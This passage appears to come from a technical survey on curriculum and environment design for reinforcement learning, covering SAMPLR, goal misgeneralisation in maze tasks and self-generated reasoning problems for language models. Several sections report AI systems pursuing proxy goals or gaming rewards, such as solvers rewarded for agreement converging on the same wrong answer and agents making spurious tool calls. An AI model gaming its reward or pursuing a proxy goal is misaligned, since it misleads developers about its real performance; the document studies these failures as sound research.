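If the designer knows the true distribution, another option is to let the teacher distort it and then correct what the student learns. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, first worked out when a distorted distribution changes the best policy. If τ is everything the student has seen and done so far and P̄ is the true distribution of levels, the value of a policy from that point on is:

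$$\overline{V}(\pi|\tau) = \sum_{\theta} \overline{P}(\theta|\tau)\,V(\pi|\tau,\theta), \qquad \overline{P}(\theta|\tau) \propto \overline{P}(\theta)\,P(\tau|\theta)$$

If τ reveals exactly which level the student is in, only one term of the sum remains, and it doesn't matter how common that level is. The distribution matters when something important stays hidden. In the gridworld, the goal's location is hidden, and moss is useful only because of how it and the goal usually occur together. The robots in the goal-reaching experiments could observe their goals, so changing how often each goal appeared did not change the best policy. This argument applies to the best possible policy, but a student with limited training can still perform worse because of a shift, even when nothing is hidden.

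Jiang and colleagues illustrated the problem with a game in which the student passes through up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct in 30% and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana is best, averaging 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the apple. A teacher that maximises regret keeps changing which fruit is correct, so the student never settles on one. Robust PLR did worse than domain randomisation in this game. It did best when the teacher controlled only the rooms and drew the correct fruit from the true distribution.

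This simple fix, called naive grounding, prevents the teacher from providing extra practice with rare hidden conditions, such as invisible ice on a road. Jiang and colleagues' full method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), allows this practice:

1. The teacher may choose an unusually icy track, and the student drives on it.
2. At each step, the method uses the true distribution and the drive so far to estimate how much ice to expect.
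3. A second simulator copies the car's exact situation but redraws the ice to match that estimate.
4. The student's action is carried out in the second simulator, and the student learns from the result there.

In the experiment, the ice rate follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution, so about 6% of the track is icy on average. If 8 of the first 20 sections were icy, the expected rate for the rest of the track is (1 + 8)/(16 + 20) = 25%, even if the teacher set the rate to 40%. The student therefore experiences ice often but doesn't come to expect it everywhere. The table gives average returns on the Formula One tracks.

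| Share of icy track | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR and naive grounding did equally well under the true distribution, so extra practice on ice helped only on unusually icy tracks. Robust PLR did worst throughout. It trained the student on less ice than domain randomisation did, so excessive caution was not the cause. Its tracks probably had less ice because regret grows with the achievable return, which is higher on dry tracks.

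SAMPLR requires a simulator that can be set to any state. It also requires a known distribution for the hidden conditions, which Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating from samples if necessary. In the moss gridworld, the designer would need to know how goals, moss and lava occur together across all possible layouts, which DRED is designed to learn from its examples. SAMPLR corrects only for distribution shift, so if the designer has 512 levels and no way to make more, it does not stop the student from memorising them.

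## Mazes with a misleading goal: finding the rare levels that correct it

In the moss gridworld, teachers that looked for the student's failures filled training with levels that contradicted the intended task. Looking for failures can help when the ordinary training levels point to the wrong task and only a few rare levels contradict that task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with simulated mice that search mazes for cheese.

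### Two goals that look alike in training

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal the designer did not intend. In the main example, the agent is a mouse that earns 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing for reaching the top-left corner. The cheese lies in that corner in almost every training maze, so a mouse that always runs there collects nearly all the reward. When the cheese is somewhere else, this mouse can still find its way through wall layouts it has never seen, but it goes to the empty corner, so the failure is not overfitting to the training levels.

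The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found a related mistake in language-model agents, which learned to call a tool in response to superficial cues that had accompanied it in training. This raised the rate of needless calls by up to 39%.

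"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, one that rewards nearly the same behaviour as the true goal on most training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by whether they distinguish the two goals. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so pursuing the proxy is not penalised. On a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy earns a true return more than C below the best possible. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

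Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share among the levels the agent will later face. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### What near-optimal training allows

Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so the two main theorems concern policies within a small margin ε of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1. V_train is a policy's average true return on the training levels, and V_deploy is the same average on the later levels.

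The first theorem covers training for the highest average return. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal on the later levels and satisfies:

$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{train}}(\pi') - \varepsilon, \qquad V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) < \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi') - \beta C$$

When distinguishing levels are rare enough, a policy can have a nearly perfect training average and still pursue the wrong goal. The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 afterwards. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

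The second theorem covers training for the lowest worst-case regret:

$$\max_{\theta} \text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) \le \min_{\pi'} \max_{\theta} \text{Regret}(\pi',\theta) + \varepsilon \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi') - \varepsilon$$

The student sees the whole maze, so a single policy can act optimally in every maze, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level. Its average return on any mixture of levels in the level space is then within ε of the best possible, however rare those levels were in the original source. If the teacher's levels fall short of the highest regret by up to δ, this margin grows to ε + δ.

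The same ε is much harder to reach in the second theorem than in the first. A regret of 0.5 on one maze in a billion barely changes a student's average return, but it makes the student fail the second theorem's condition for any ε below 0.5. The second theorem gives a reason to aim for low worst-case regret, but it doesn't guarantee that a training run will achieve it.

Training for the best worst-case return does not work as a substitute. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner task by having teachers look for mazes where the student's return was lowest. In most runs, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the level buffer, compared with about 18% when mazes with the cheese in the corner were drawn at random. The students did badly even on ordinary mazes.

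### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal in advance, but once the teacher finds levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, the student must be able to train on them. If every available level fits both goals, choosing among them cannot help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent with the wrong one.

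The reward must also be correct on the distinguishing levels. Designers are most likely to get the reward wrong in unusual situations, which a regret-based teacher looks for. Suppose a programming error rewards hitting a wall in one maze in 10,000. A student that behaves as intended has high regret there, so the teacher would keep replaying that maze until the student learned to hit the wall. Domain randomisation would rarely show the student that maze.

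The second theorem assumes that the student can see everything relevant about the level. When it cannot, as in the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues, even the best policy may have some regret. The margin then becomes ε + g, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable average regret on the later levels. If these two regrets are 0.5 and 0.1, a student can meet the training condition and still fall 0.4 + ε short. The moss gridworld hides the goal from the student, so the poor results of regret-based teachers there do not contradict the theorem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues, which applies further criteria once the worst-case regret can go no lower.

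### Three tasks and five degrees of rarity

The experiments used three tasks in 13 × 13 mazes, where each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
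| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Opening a chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is usually sensible when there are only three, but it wastes the student's time when there are ten keys and three chests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained students with α at 0, at 1, and at values from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They compared domain randomisation with Robust PLR, which filters random levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. Each training batch contained 256 levels, and the two regret-based methods kept a buffer of 4,096. The table gives the expected number of distinguishing levels in random draws of different sizes.

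| Share of distinguishing levels | In a million draws | In a batch of 256 | In 4,096 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 2.6 | 41 |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 26 | 410 |

In the two cheese tasks, a student trained for 200 million steps, or about 1.6 million levels with domain randomisation. If 1 in 1,000 levels is distinguishing, the student sees about 1,600 of them, roughly one in every four batches. All the other levels reward going to the corner.

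The share of distinguishing levels needed to teach the right goal depends on the task. Domain randomisation needed about 10% in the corner and keys tasks, but 1% was enough in the dish task. In an earlier experiment with the platform game CoinRun, which the study cites, 2% was enough. Every regret-based method succeeded with 1% in the corner task.

The students that failed did so because they had learned the wrong goal. They still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

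The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is in the student's observations. Each observation is a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish six identical grids and the cheese only one, to make the student more likely to learn the wrong goal. With a single grid for the dish, even domain randomisation was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra grids made domain randomisation much more likely to teach the wrong goal but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

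Those methods simulated about three times as many steps as domain randomisation, because their students also play levels just to score them. To check whether more training would close the gap, the researchers ran domain randomisation for 1.5 billion steps in the dish task. At a share of 1 in 1,000, the students learned the right goal. At lower shares, they still did worse than students trained for 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods. So extra simulation cannot explain the whole advantage in this task, although these longer experiments had only three runs per setting.

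### Filtering waits for rare levels, editing copies them

If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is near 0 on a maze with the cheese there and near 1 on most solvable mazes with the cheese elsewhere. A teacher that measures regret accurately will therefore keep and replay the distinguishing mazes. In both cheese tasks, the regret-based teachers served distinguishing levels more often than the source did.

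A filtering teacher cannot amplify distinguishing levels until it has drawn one. With the study's settings, Robust PLR draws about 3.1 million new levels in a 200-million-step run. If 1 in 100,000 levels is distinguishing, only about 31 of those drawn will be. If the source contains none, the teacher has nothing to amplify.

ACCEL draws half as many new levels, but it can make edited copies of the ones it finds. In the main experiments, the edits could change walls or move the mouse's starting point but not the cheese, so an edited copy of a distinguishing level was usually distinguishing too.

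This can quickly turn one distinguishing level into many. Suppose the teacher replays and copies as many distinguishing levels as fit in a batch of 256, and every copy scores well enough to stay in the buffer. One level becomes 256 after eight rounds of editing, and another 15 rounds fill the buffer of 4,096. A full run has about 6,100 rounds. Real growth is slower because some copies are unsolvable and regret falls as the student improves.

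With the exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of corrective levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested. Robust PLR with estimated regret was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods.

The edits never move the cheese, so all copies of a level have it in the same cell, and a buffer full of copies may cover only a few cheese positions. The researchers tested students in one maze with the cheese in each free cell. Some students failed to find it in certain positions, but students from more advanced teachers, or from sources with more distinguishing levels, found it in more places. In another experiment, distinguishing levels had the cheese only in a small square near the corner. Some students of regret-based teachers still learned to find it anywhere in the maze, while domain randomisation did badly whatever the size of the square.

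Three further versions of ACCEL show how much depends on what the edits can change:

- In one version, the last of the twelve edits redraws the type of level with the same odds as the source. At α = 0.001, a copy of a distinguishing level then has a 99.9% chance of becoming an ordinary one. This version was less robust than the main one.
- A second version redraws the type in only about 65% of copies, and its results fell between those two.
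- A third version moves the cheese to a random cell, or chooses at random whether keys or chests are scarce. It filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even when the source contained none.

The last result shows that editing can supply levels that filtering cannot, but the edits also gave ACCEL access to levels that the other methods did not have. A designer who knows that the cheese can move could place it at random from the start, which is the α = 1 setting, where students do well without an adaptive teacher. Editing is more useful when the designer doesn't know which features are correlated in the source levels, because random edits may separate them.

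### Keys and chests: a flexible teacher with a biased score

In the keys task, editing with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. The estimate, similar to MaxMC, was the student's best return so far on a level minus its current average. It works only if the student has done well on the level at least once.

A student carrying a key through a maze with ten chests will often come across a chest by chance. If the maze has only three chests, the student is much less likely to open them all. An example with invented numbers illustrates this. It ignores discounting, and the student can open at most three chests in either level.

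| Level | Best possible | Best so far | Current average | Exact regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Distinguishing levels have higher exact regret than ordinary levels, but lower estimated regret. With the estimate, neither Robust PLR nor ACCEL increased the share of distinguishing levels in this task. ACCEL did worse, apparently because it also fills its buffer with copies of the ordinary levels that the estimate wrongly ranks higher.

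The same editing method worked at every share above zero when it used the exact regret, so the problem was the estimate. But calculating the exact regret meant checking 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests in every level. Most realistic tasks don't allow such a calculation, and Rutherford and colleagues found that the usual estimates were also poor in robot navigation.

A biased score can also badly distort filtering. In Mead and colleagues' key mazes, PLR did very poorly with MaxMC, which missed the hardest levels. With keys and chests, the limits on ACCEL's edits may have made the problem worse. In the main experiment, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so copying could only reinforce a bad choice. The version that redrew the type in 65% of copies did just as badly, but its edits almost never create a distinguishing level when such levels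 are rare in the source.

### Why students learn the wrong goal first

The first theorem does not explain why training would find the policy that goes to the corner when the correct policy has a higher average return. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simpler version of the corner task, an empty 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was at a random position in 40% to 70% of levels and in the corner in the rest.

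Even with so many distinguishing levels, the students went through other strategies before they learned to seek the cheese. At first they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Many then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese on the way if they could, and only later went directly to the cheese. Each stage lasted a long time and ended abruptly. If training had stopped during either of the first two stages, the student would have gone past or away from the cheese in many new levels.

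Elliott and colleagues explain the order as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They analysed an idealised Bayesian learner, which shifts its belief between policies as it sees more episodes. Let policy 1 be simple and policy 2 more complex but better. Ignoring smaller terms, the learner favours policy 1 after n episodes as long as:

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}{G_1 - G_2}$$

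G is a policy's average regret on the training levels. λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower when more settings of the neural network's weights near the solution do about equally well. In the experiments, estimates of λ averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

When distinguishing levels are rare, the policy that goes to the corner has only slightly more regret than the correct one, so the right-hand side is large and the simple policy lasts longer. Halving the difference in regret slightly more than doubles the number of episodes needed. A teacher that replays distinguishing levels increases this difference, which should shorten the period in which the student pursues the wrong goal. But Elliott and colleagues did not test a regret-based teacher, and nobody has established how closely ordinary training matches the idealised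 learner.

The student may also keep traces of a goal it learned early. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour in small mazes, then trained copies of them on a second object. They tested the agents by offering pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes not seen in training. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, much as the prominent dish attracted the mouse.

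This suggests that a teacher should find distinguishing levels early, before the agent has learned the wrong goal. The evidence is indirect, though, because the second-stage mazes in this comparison contained only the new object, so an agent that still valued the old object lost no reward. A mouse that runs to the corner on a distinguishing level misses the reward for reaching the cheese.

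## Reasoning problems for language models: written by the model or drawn from a dataset

Developers who train language models to reason also have to decide where their levels come from. Here, a level is a problem with a checkable answer, such as a competition math question, and the student is the language model. The model writes a solution, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

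The developer can select problems from an existing dataset, write programs that generate them, or train a language model to write them. Datasets are finite; MATH, a common one, has about 12,000 competition problems, and GSM8K has about 8,000 grade-school ones. A model can in principle write unlimited problems, but they come without reliable answers.

### When eight attempts teach nothing

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant, which does without a value estimate. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

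$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. For a group of eight attempts, the values are:

| Successes | A after a success | A after a failure | Average of A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

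If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every A is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. The last column gives the problem's learnability, estimated from the eight attempts. Standard GRPO also divides A by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives every group with both successes and failures the same average A², but groups whose rewards are all the same still contribute nothing.

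A model can fail a problem eight times in a row and still be able to solve it occasionally. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will succeed at least once in about a third of groups of eight attempts, and one that solves it 1% of the time will do so in about 8% of them.

### Selecting problems by success rate

In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to existing datasets. For each training batch, their teacher draws four times as many problems as it needs, lets the model attempt each one eight times and keeps the problems with the highest learnability. They tested the method on small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO and two algorithms that do estimate values, PPO and VinePPO. VinePPO makes its estimates from many extra attempts.

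| Algorithm and dataset | Test accuracy without selection | Test accuracy with selection | Reduction in steps to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K (57,000 problems) | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

Counting training steps overstates the method's speedup, because estimating success rates takes extra attempts. With PPO, selection raised sampling time from 20 to 80 seconds per step. The update took 200 seconds with or without selection, so each step became 27% longer, and the speedup on MATH falls from 2.5 times when measured in steps to about 2 times when measured in running time. VinePPO already makes so many attempts that selection added only 2.5% to its running time.

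Selection did not reduce overfitting. On GSM8K, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and the ratio between them was the same with and without selection. Foster and colleagues also tried storing the selected problems in a buffer and refreshing it occasionally, as Rutherford and colleagues did for robot navigation. With the buffer, the language models overfitted massively, so LILO repeats the selection for every batch.

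As the model improved on GSM8K, problems of intermediate difficulty also became harder for the teacher to find, and the researchers had to double the number of candidates. A high learnability score also doesn't guarantee progress. When the researchers applied the method to a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, the method found plenty of problems with high scores, but the model's accuracy barely rose. A question about the result of a coin flip would get the highest possible score, for the same reason as the T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student.

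Another common approach, DAPO, skips the separate scoring stage. It attempts more problems than the batch needs, discards groups of attempts that all receive the same reward, and continues until the batch is full. This too takes a lot of compute once few problems in the dataset give mixed results.

### Programs that raise the difficulty

A program can supply new problems indefinitely and also check the answers. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such programs by hand, covering tasks such as sorting numbers, integrating functions and solving Sudoku. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For an integration problem, the program differentiates a function, and the model must recover the original from the derivative.

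Each program has a difficulty setting, such as the length of the list to sort, and adjusts it separately:

1. Training starts at difficulty 0.
2. The program draws each problem's difficulty uniformly from a range.
3. Once the model has made enough attempts at the top of the range and at least 90% of them are correct, the top rises by one.
4. When the range becomes too wide, the bottom rises as well, so that easy problems drop out.

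At 90% accuracy, about 57% of groups of eight contain at least one failure, so the hardest problems are still useful when the range moves up.

Zeng and colleagues compared the adaptive difficulty range with fixed ranges on sorting and multiplication, using a 7-billion-parameter model. With a fixed range of 0 to 1, the model soon mastered every problem, so the share of problems with mixed results fell to zero. With 0 to 100, most problems were unsuitable and the model learned slowly. The adaptive range did as well as or better than a fixed range of 0 to 20, even though that range matched the difficulty of the test on the same task.

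They then trained four models on 256 programs at once. After 400 steps, the highest difficulty the models had reached ranged from 0 to 12 depending on the program. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of these levels but gave consistently worse results. No single range suits every program, because one step of difficulty is not equivalent across programs.

Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of programs, training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of them and testing on 50 others. Each increase improved the results. One sorting program can produce endless lists of numbers, but adding more problems of the same kind helps less than adding new kinds.

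Two further experiments compared the programs with existing datasets. The first started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on a dataset of about 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 programs for 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, while another 3,600 GPU-hours on the old dataset raised it by 0.49. The programs produced the larger gain with less than a third of the compute, but their problems were also new to the model, and a different dataset might have helped as well.

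The second experiment avoids this difficulty because it started from a model with no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning. With the same setup and number of steps, training on the programs beat training on DeepMath-103K, a dataset of about 103,000 mathematics problems, by about 2 points. Part of the lead came from benchmarks in coding and logic, which DeepMath-103K doesn't cover, but the programs also led on most mathematics benchmarks.

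### Growing the range of settings

The RLVE comparisons change several things at once, including the kinds of problem. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) kept the generator the same and varied only the settings available to it. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a setting specifies how many numbers there are, how large they can be and which operations are allowed. Unlike the RLVE programs, the generators in this study have no single scale from easy to hard.

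Their teacher stores settings in a buffer and scores each by a rough estimate of regret. A problem's score is 1 minus its success rate if the model has solved it at least once, and 0 otherwise. Like ACCEL, the teacher replays and edits high-scoring settings and occasionally adds random ones. Competing teachers either chose from a fixed pool of settings spread over the whole range or drew new random settings at every step.

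| Task | Training steps | Best fixed-pool teacher | Fresh random settings | Growing buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 200 | 44.3% | 44.7% | 50.9% |
| Sokoban | 200 | 41.1% | 37.6% | 45.2% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 200 | 29.1% | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| Dice probabilities | 500 | 33.3% | 23.4% | 71.8% |
| Largest island in a grid | 500 | 52.0% | 45.2% | 73.7% |

In the two longer runs, the other methods levelled off after 100 to 200 steps, while the growing-buffer method kept improving. The extra compute used by DAPO, a filtering method, doesn't explain the difference. In the dice task, the researchers limited DAPO to the same 256,000 attempts as the other methods, and it reached 25.4%.

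Adding random new settings to a replay teacher left accuracy on the dice task at 33.5%, while adding edits to existing settings raised it to 62.5%. As with robot goals, building on what the student can already partly do works better than relying on random draws.

Unlike an ordinary fixed dataset, the fixed pool here could still produce new problems from each setting. The models were therefore held back by a shortage of suitable difficulty levels, and a stored list of problems would presumably have worked no better.

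### A model that writes its own problems

Programmed generators need experts to write them. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write them, but found it hard to maintain quality without human help. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses neither programmed generators nor a dataset. It makes two copies of one language model. The proposer is a learned generator that writes mathematics problems, and the solver is the student.

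1. The proposer writes problems, and the solver attempts each one several times without learning from it.
2. The proposer earns the most when the solver's most common answer accounts for half of its attempts.
3. After a few updates, the proposer stops learning and writes a new set of problems. The teacher keeps those with an intermediate level of agreement.
4. The solver trains on them, with its own most common answer standing in for the correct one.
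5. The cycle repeats with the improved solver.

The proposer's reward for a problem q is:

$$R(q) = \min(s,\,1-s) - \lambda\,\frac{|C|}{|B|}$$

Here s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, B is the batch of problems, C is the group of similarly worded problems in B that contains q, and λ is the weight of the repetition penalty.

Suppose the solver attempts a problem ten times and answers 12 six times, 15 three times and 9 once. Then s is 0.6, and the proposer receives a reward of 0.4 before the penalty. Training pushes the solver towards 12, even if the right answer is 15. The solver's answers may also vary because the question makes no sense, and the proposer receives the same reward for that variation.

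According to the project page for *R-Zero*, the average score of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 48.1 after one cycle and to 49.1 after three, so the first cycle produced about 84% of the total gain. With an untrained proposer, the score reached only 44.4, so training the proposer clearly helped.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of logic puzzles to separate the effect of lacking true answers from the effect of having models write the problems. In the puzzles, some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The models generated solutions, judged them, and trained to prefer the ones judged correct. After one round, a 4-billion-parameter model that judged its own solutions reached 40.7%, compared with 46.6% when the researchers supplied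 the true answers. The best self-judged version reached 44.8%, and the best version with true answers reached 53.3%. A 12-billion-parameter model nearly closed the gap, at 52.8% against 53.6%, when it revised its solutions over several turns. Training on a model's own judgments can therefore work nearly as well as training with true answers, but this took a larger model and a lot of extra computation.

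### Old problems in new words

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) ran the R-Zero cycle for longer and found that the smaller model's score fell from 49.1 after the third cycle to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to where it started. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

They traced the decline to repetition that the penalty misses. The penalty compares problems only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat ideas from earlier cycles. It also compares only wording. A puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of different vehicles share few words but require the same equations. The share of new problems that a separate language model judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, even as the penalty decreased.

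Their remedy is to keep a memory of all earlier problems, so that the teacher can penalise similarity across cycles, and to compare problems by method of solution instead of wording. A second language model translates each problem into a short program, and the teacher measures how similar the programs are. The solver also trains on some old problems so that it doesn't forget them.

With these changes, the smaller model kept improving and reached 52.6 after five cycles. After three cycles it was at 50.7, only 1.6 points above R-Zero after the same number. The larger model reached 56.5. Removing the memory lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1. At the end, 53% of new problems were still equivalent to earlier ones.

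*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that the proposals narrow even sooner, between the first and second cycles. Over that cycle, the smaller solver's measured success rate on new problems rose from 50% to 86%, so most of them were too easy to use. Counts of repeated wording hardly changed, so they did not reveal the narrowing.

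To counter this, they ban a random part of the proposer's vocabulary, usually 15% or 25%, and change the banned part with every batch. A proposer that keeps using one question template then can't always write it. They never ban the words and symbols needed to mark the question and the answer.

After five cycles with 25% of the vocabulary blocked, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 39.4% without blocking. The untrained model had scored 38.9%, so five cycles without blocking had added only 0.5 percentage points. The largest improvement came on a competition benchmark where the unblocked model's results varied widely. For the 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 15% raised the average from 38.3% to 39.3%, while blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5%.

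Problems can become more varied without becoming more reliable. With or without blocking, the proposer's answers became less accurate, with between 56% and 81% correct in the first cycle and between 32% and 39% in the last. Dineen and colleagues therefore had an outside model solve the larger proposer's final problems and kept only those where the answers matched. A fresh 4-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining problems scored 41.3% if the proposer had worked with blocking and 38.2% if it hadn't. Some of the benefit of blocking therefore comes from the problems themselves and does not depend on unreliable labels.

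### Gating problems and grounding rewards

Coding tasks allow a check that R-Zero lacks, because a computer can run the code. An earlier system, *Absolute Zero* (2025), had one model both propose and solve coding tasks. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to separate two ways of applying the check.

In the main task, the proposer writes a Python program with an input, and the solver predicts what the program prints. A gate admits a program to training only if it runs without error and prints the same output on two runs. Grounding concerns the rewards for problems already in training. A grounded solver gets a reward for matching the program's real output, while an ungrounded one gets a larger reward when more of its 16 attempts agree, whether or not they are right. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the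 real output or the output the proposer claimed.

Python programs can give different outputs on different runs, for example when they print a set in arbitrary order. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a small language of 15 operations, whose programs always output a single whole number. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. Untrained models solved about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language.

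| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python, gate | Python, no gate | Small language, gate | Small language, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 71 | 0.2 | 61 | 50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | – | 0.6 | – | 58 |
| Real output | Agreement | 67 | 0.2 | 63 | 38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67 | 0.7 | 60 | 18 |

Every combination worked with the gate, including the one in which neither reward used the real output. In Python, all of them failed without the gate. Grounding the solver's reward did not prevent this because the pool filled with programs that have no stable output to predict.

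In the small language, where every valid program has exactly one output, a grounded solver stayed near its starting level without the gate, while an ungrounded one got worse. How much the gate matters therefore depends partly on how many unsound problems the proposer can write.

Solvers rewarded for agreement failed differently, by learning to give the same answer every time, which earns the full reward even when the answer is wrong. Ambiguous problems did not lower this reward, so nothing discouraged the solvers from learning from them.

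Giving the proposer access to real outputs made this happen faster in Python. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner, more regular programs, on which the solver settles into a common answer sooner. The reward rules may be another reason. If all the solver's attempts agree on a wrong answer, the solver gets the maximum reward for agreement and the proposer gets the maximum for a problem that the solver fails, so the rewards don't push either one to change.

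The evidence for this effect is limited. Both Python runs ended near zero, so they differed only in speed. In the small language, the model with the better-informed proposer finished at 38%, against 18% for the other.

The researchers also tested a leaky gate, with claimed outputs for the proposer and agreement for the solver. When the gate admitted 5% of the programs that should have failed, test accuracy barely changed, going from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44. A developer who watched only test accuracy would have had little warning of its collapse, because it was still 65.1% when the gate admitted 20% of those programs and 0.4% when it admitted 40%.

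In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then let through 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under a strict gate throughout. The leak did more harm here than when it started earlier, which is odd, so individual runs may vary too much for the thresholds to be exact.

Even with a strict gate, the supply of new problems dwindled, and late in training fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. In the fully grounded run, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored problems, and stopped improving after about 440. By then the generator had in effect become a small, fixed dataset.

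### The missing comparison with a fixed dataset

The main comparisons for R-Zero, its two remedies, and the work of Pu and colleagues are between a model trained on self-written problems and either an untrained model or one trained with another self-writing method. None of them includes a model trained on an existing dataset with the same compute. Qi and colleagues come closest to that comparison, but they used the same problems in every version and changed only the source of the labels.

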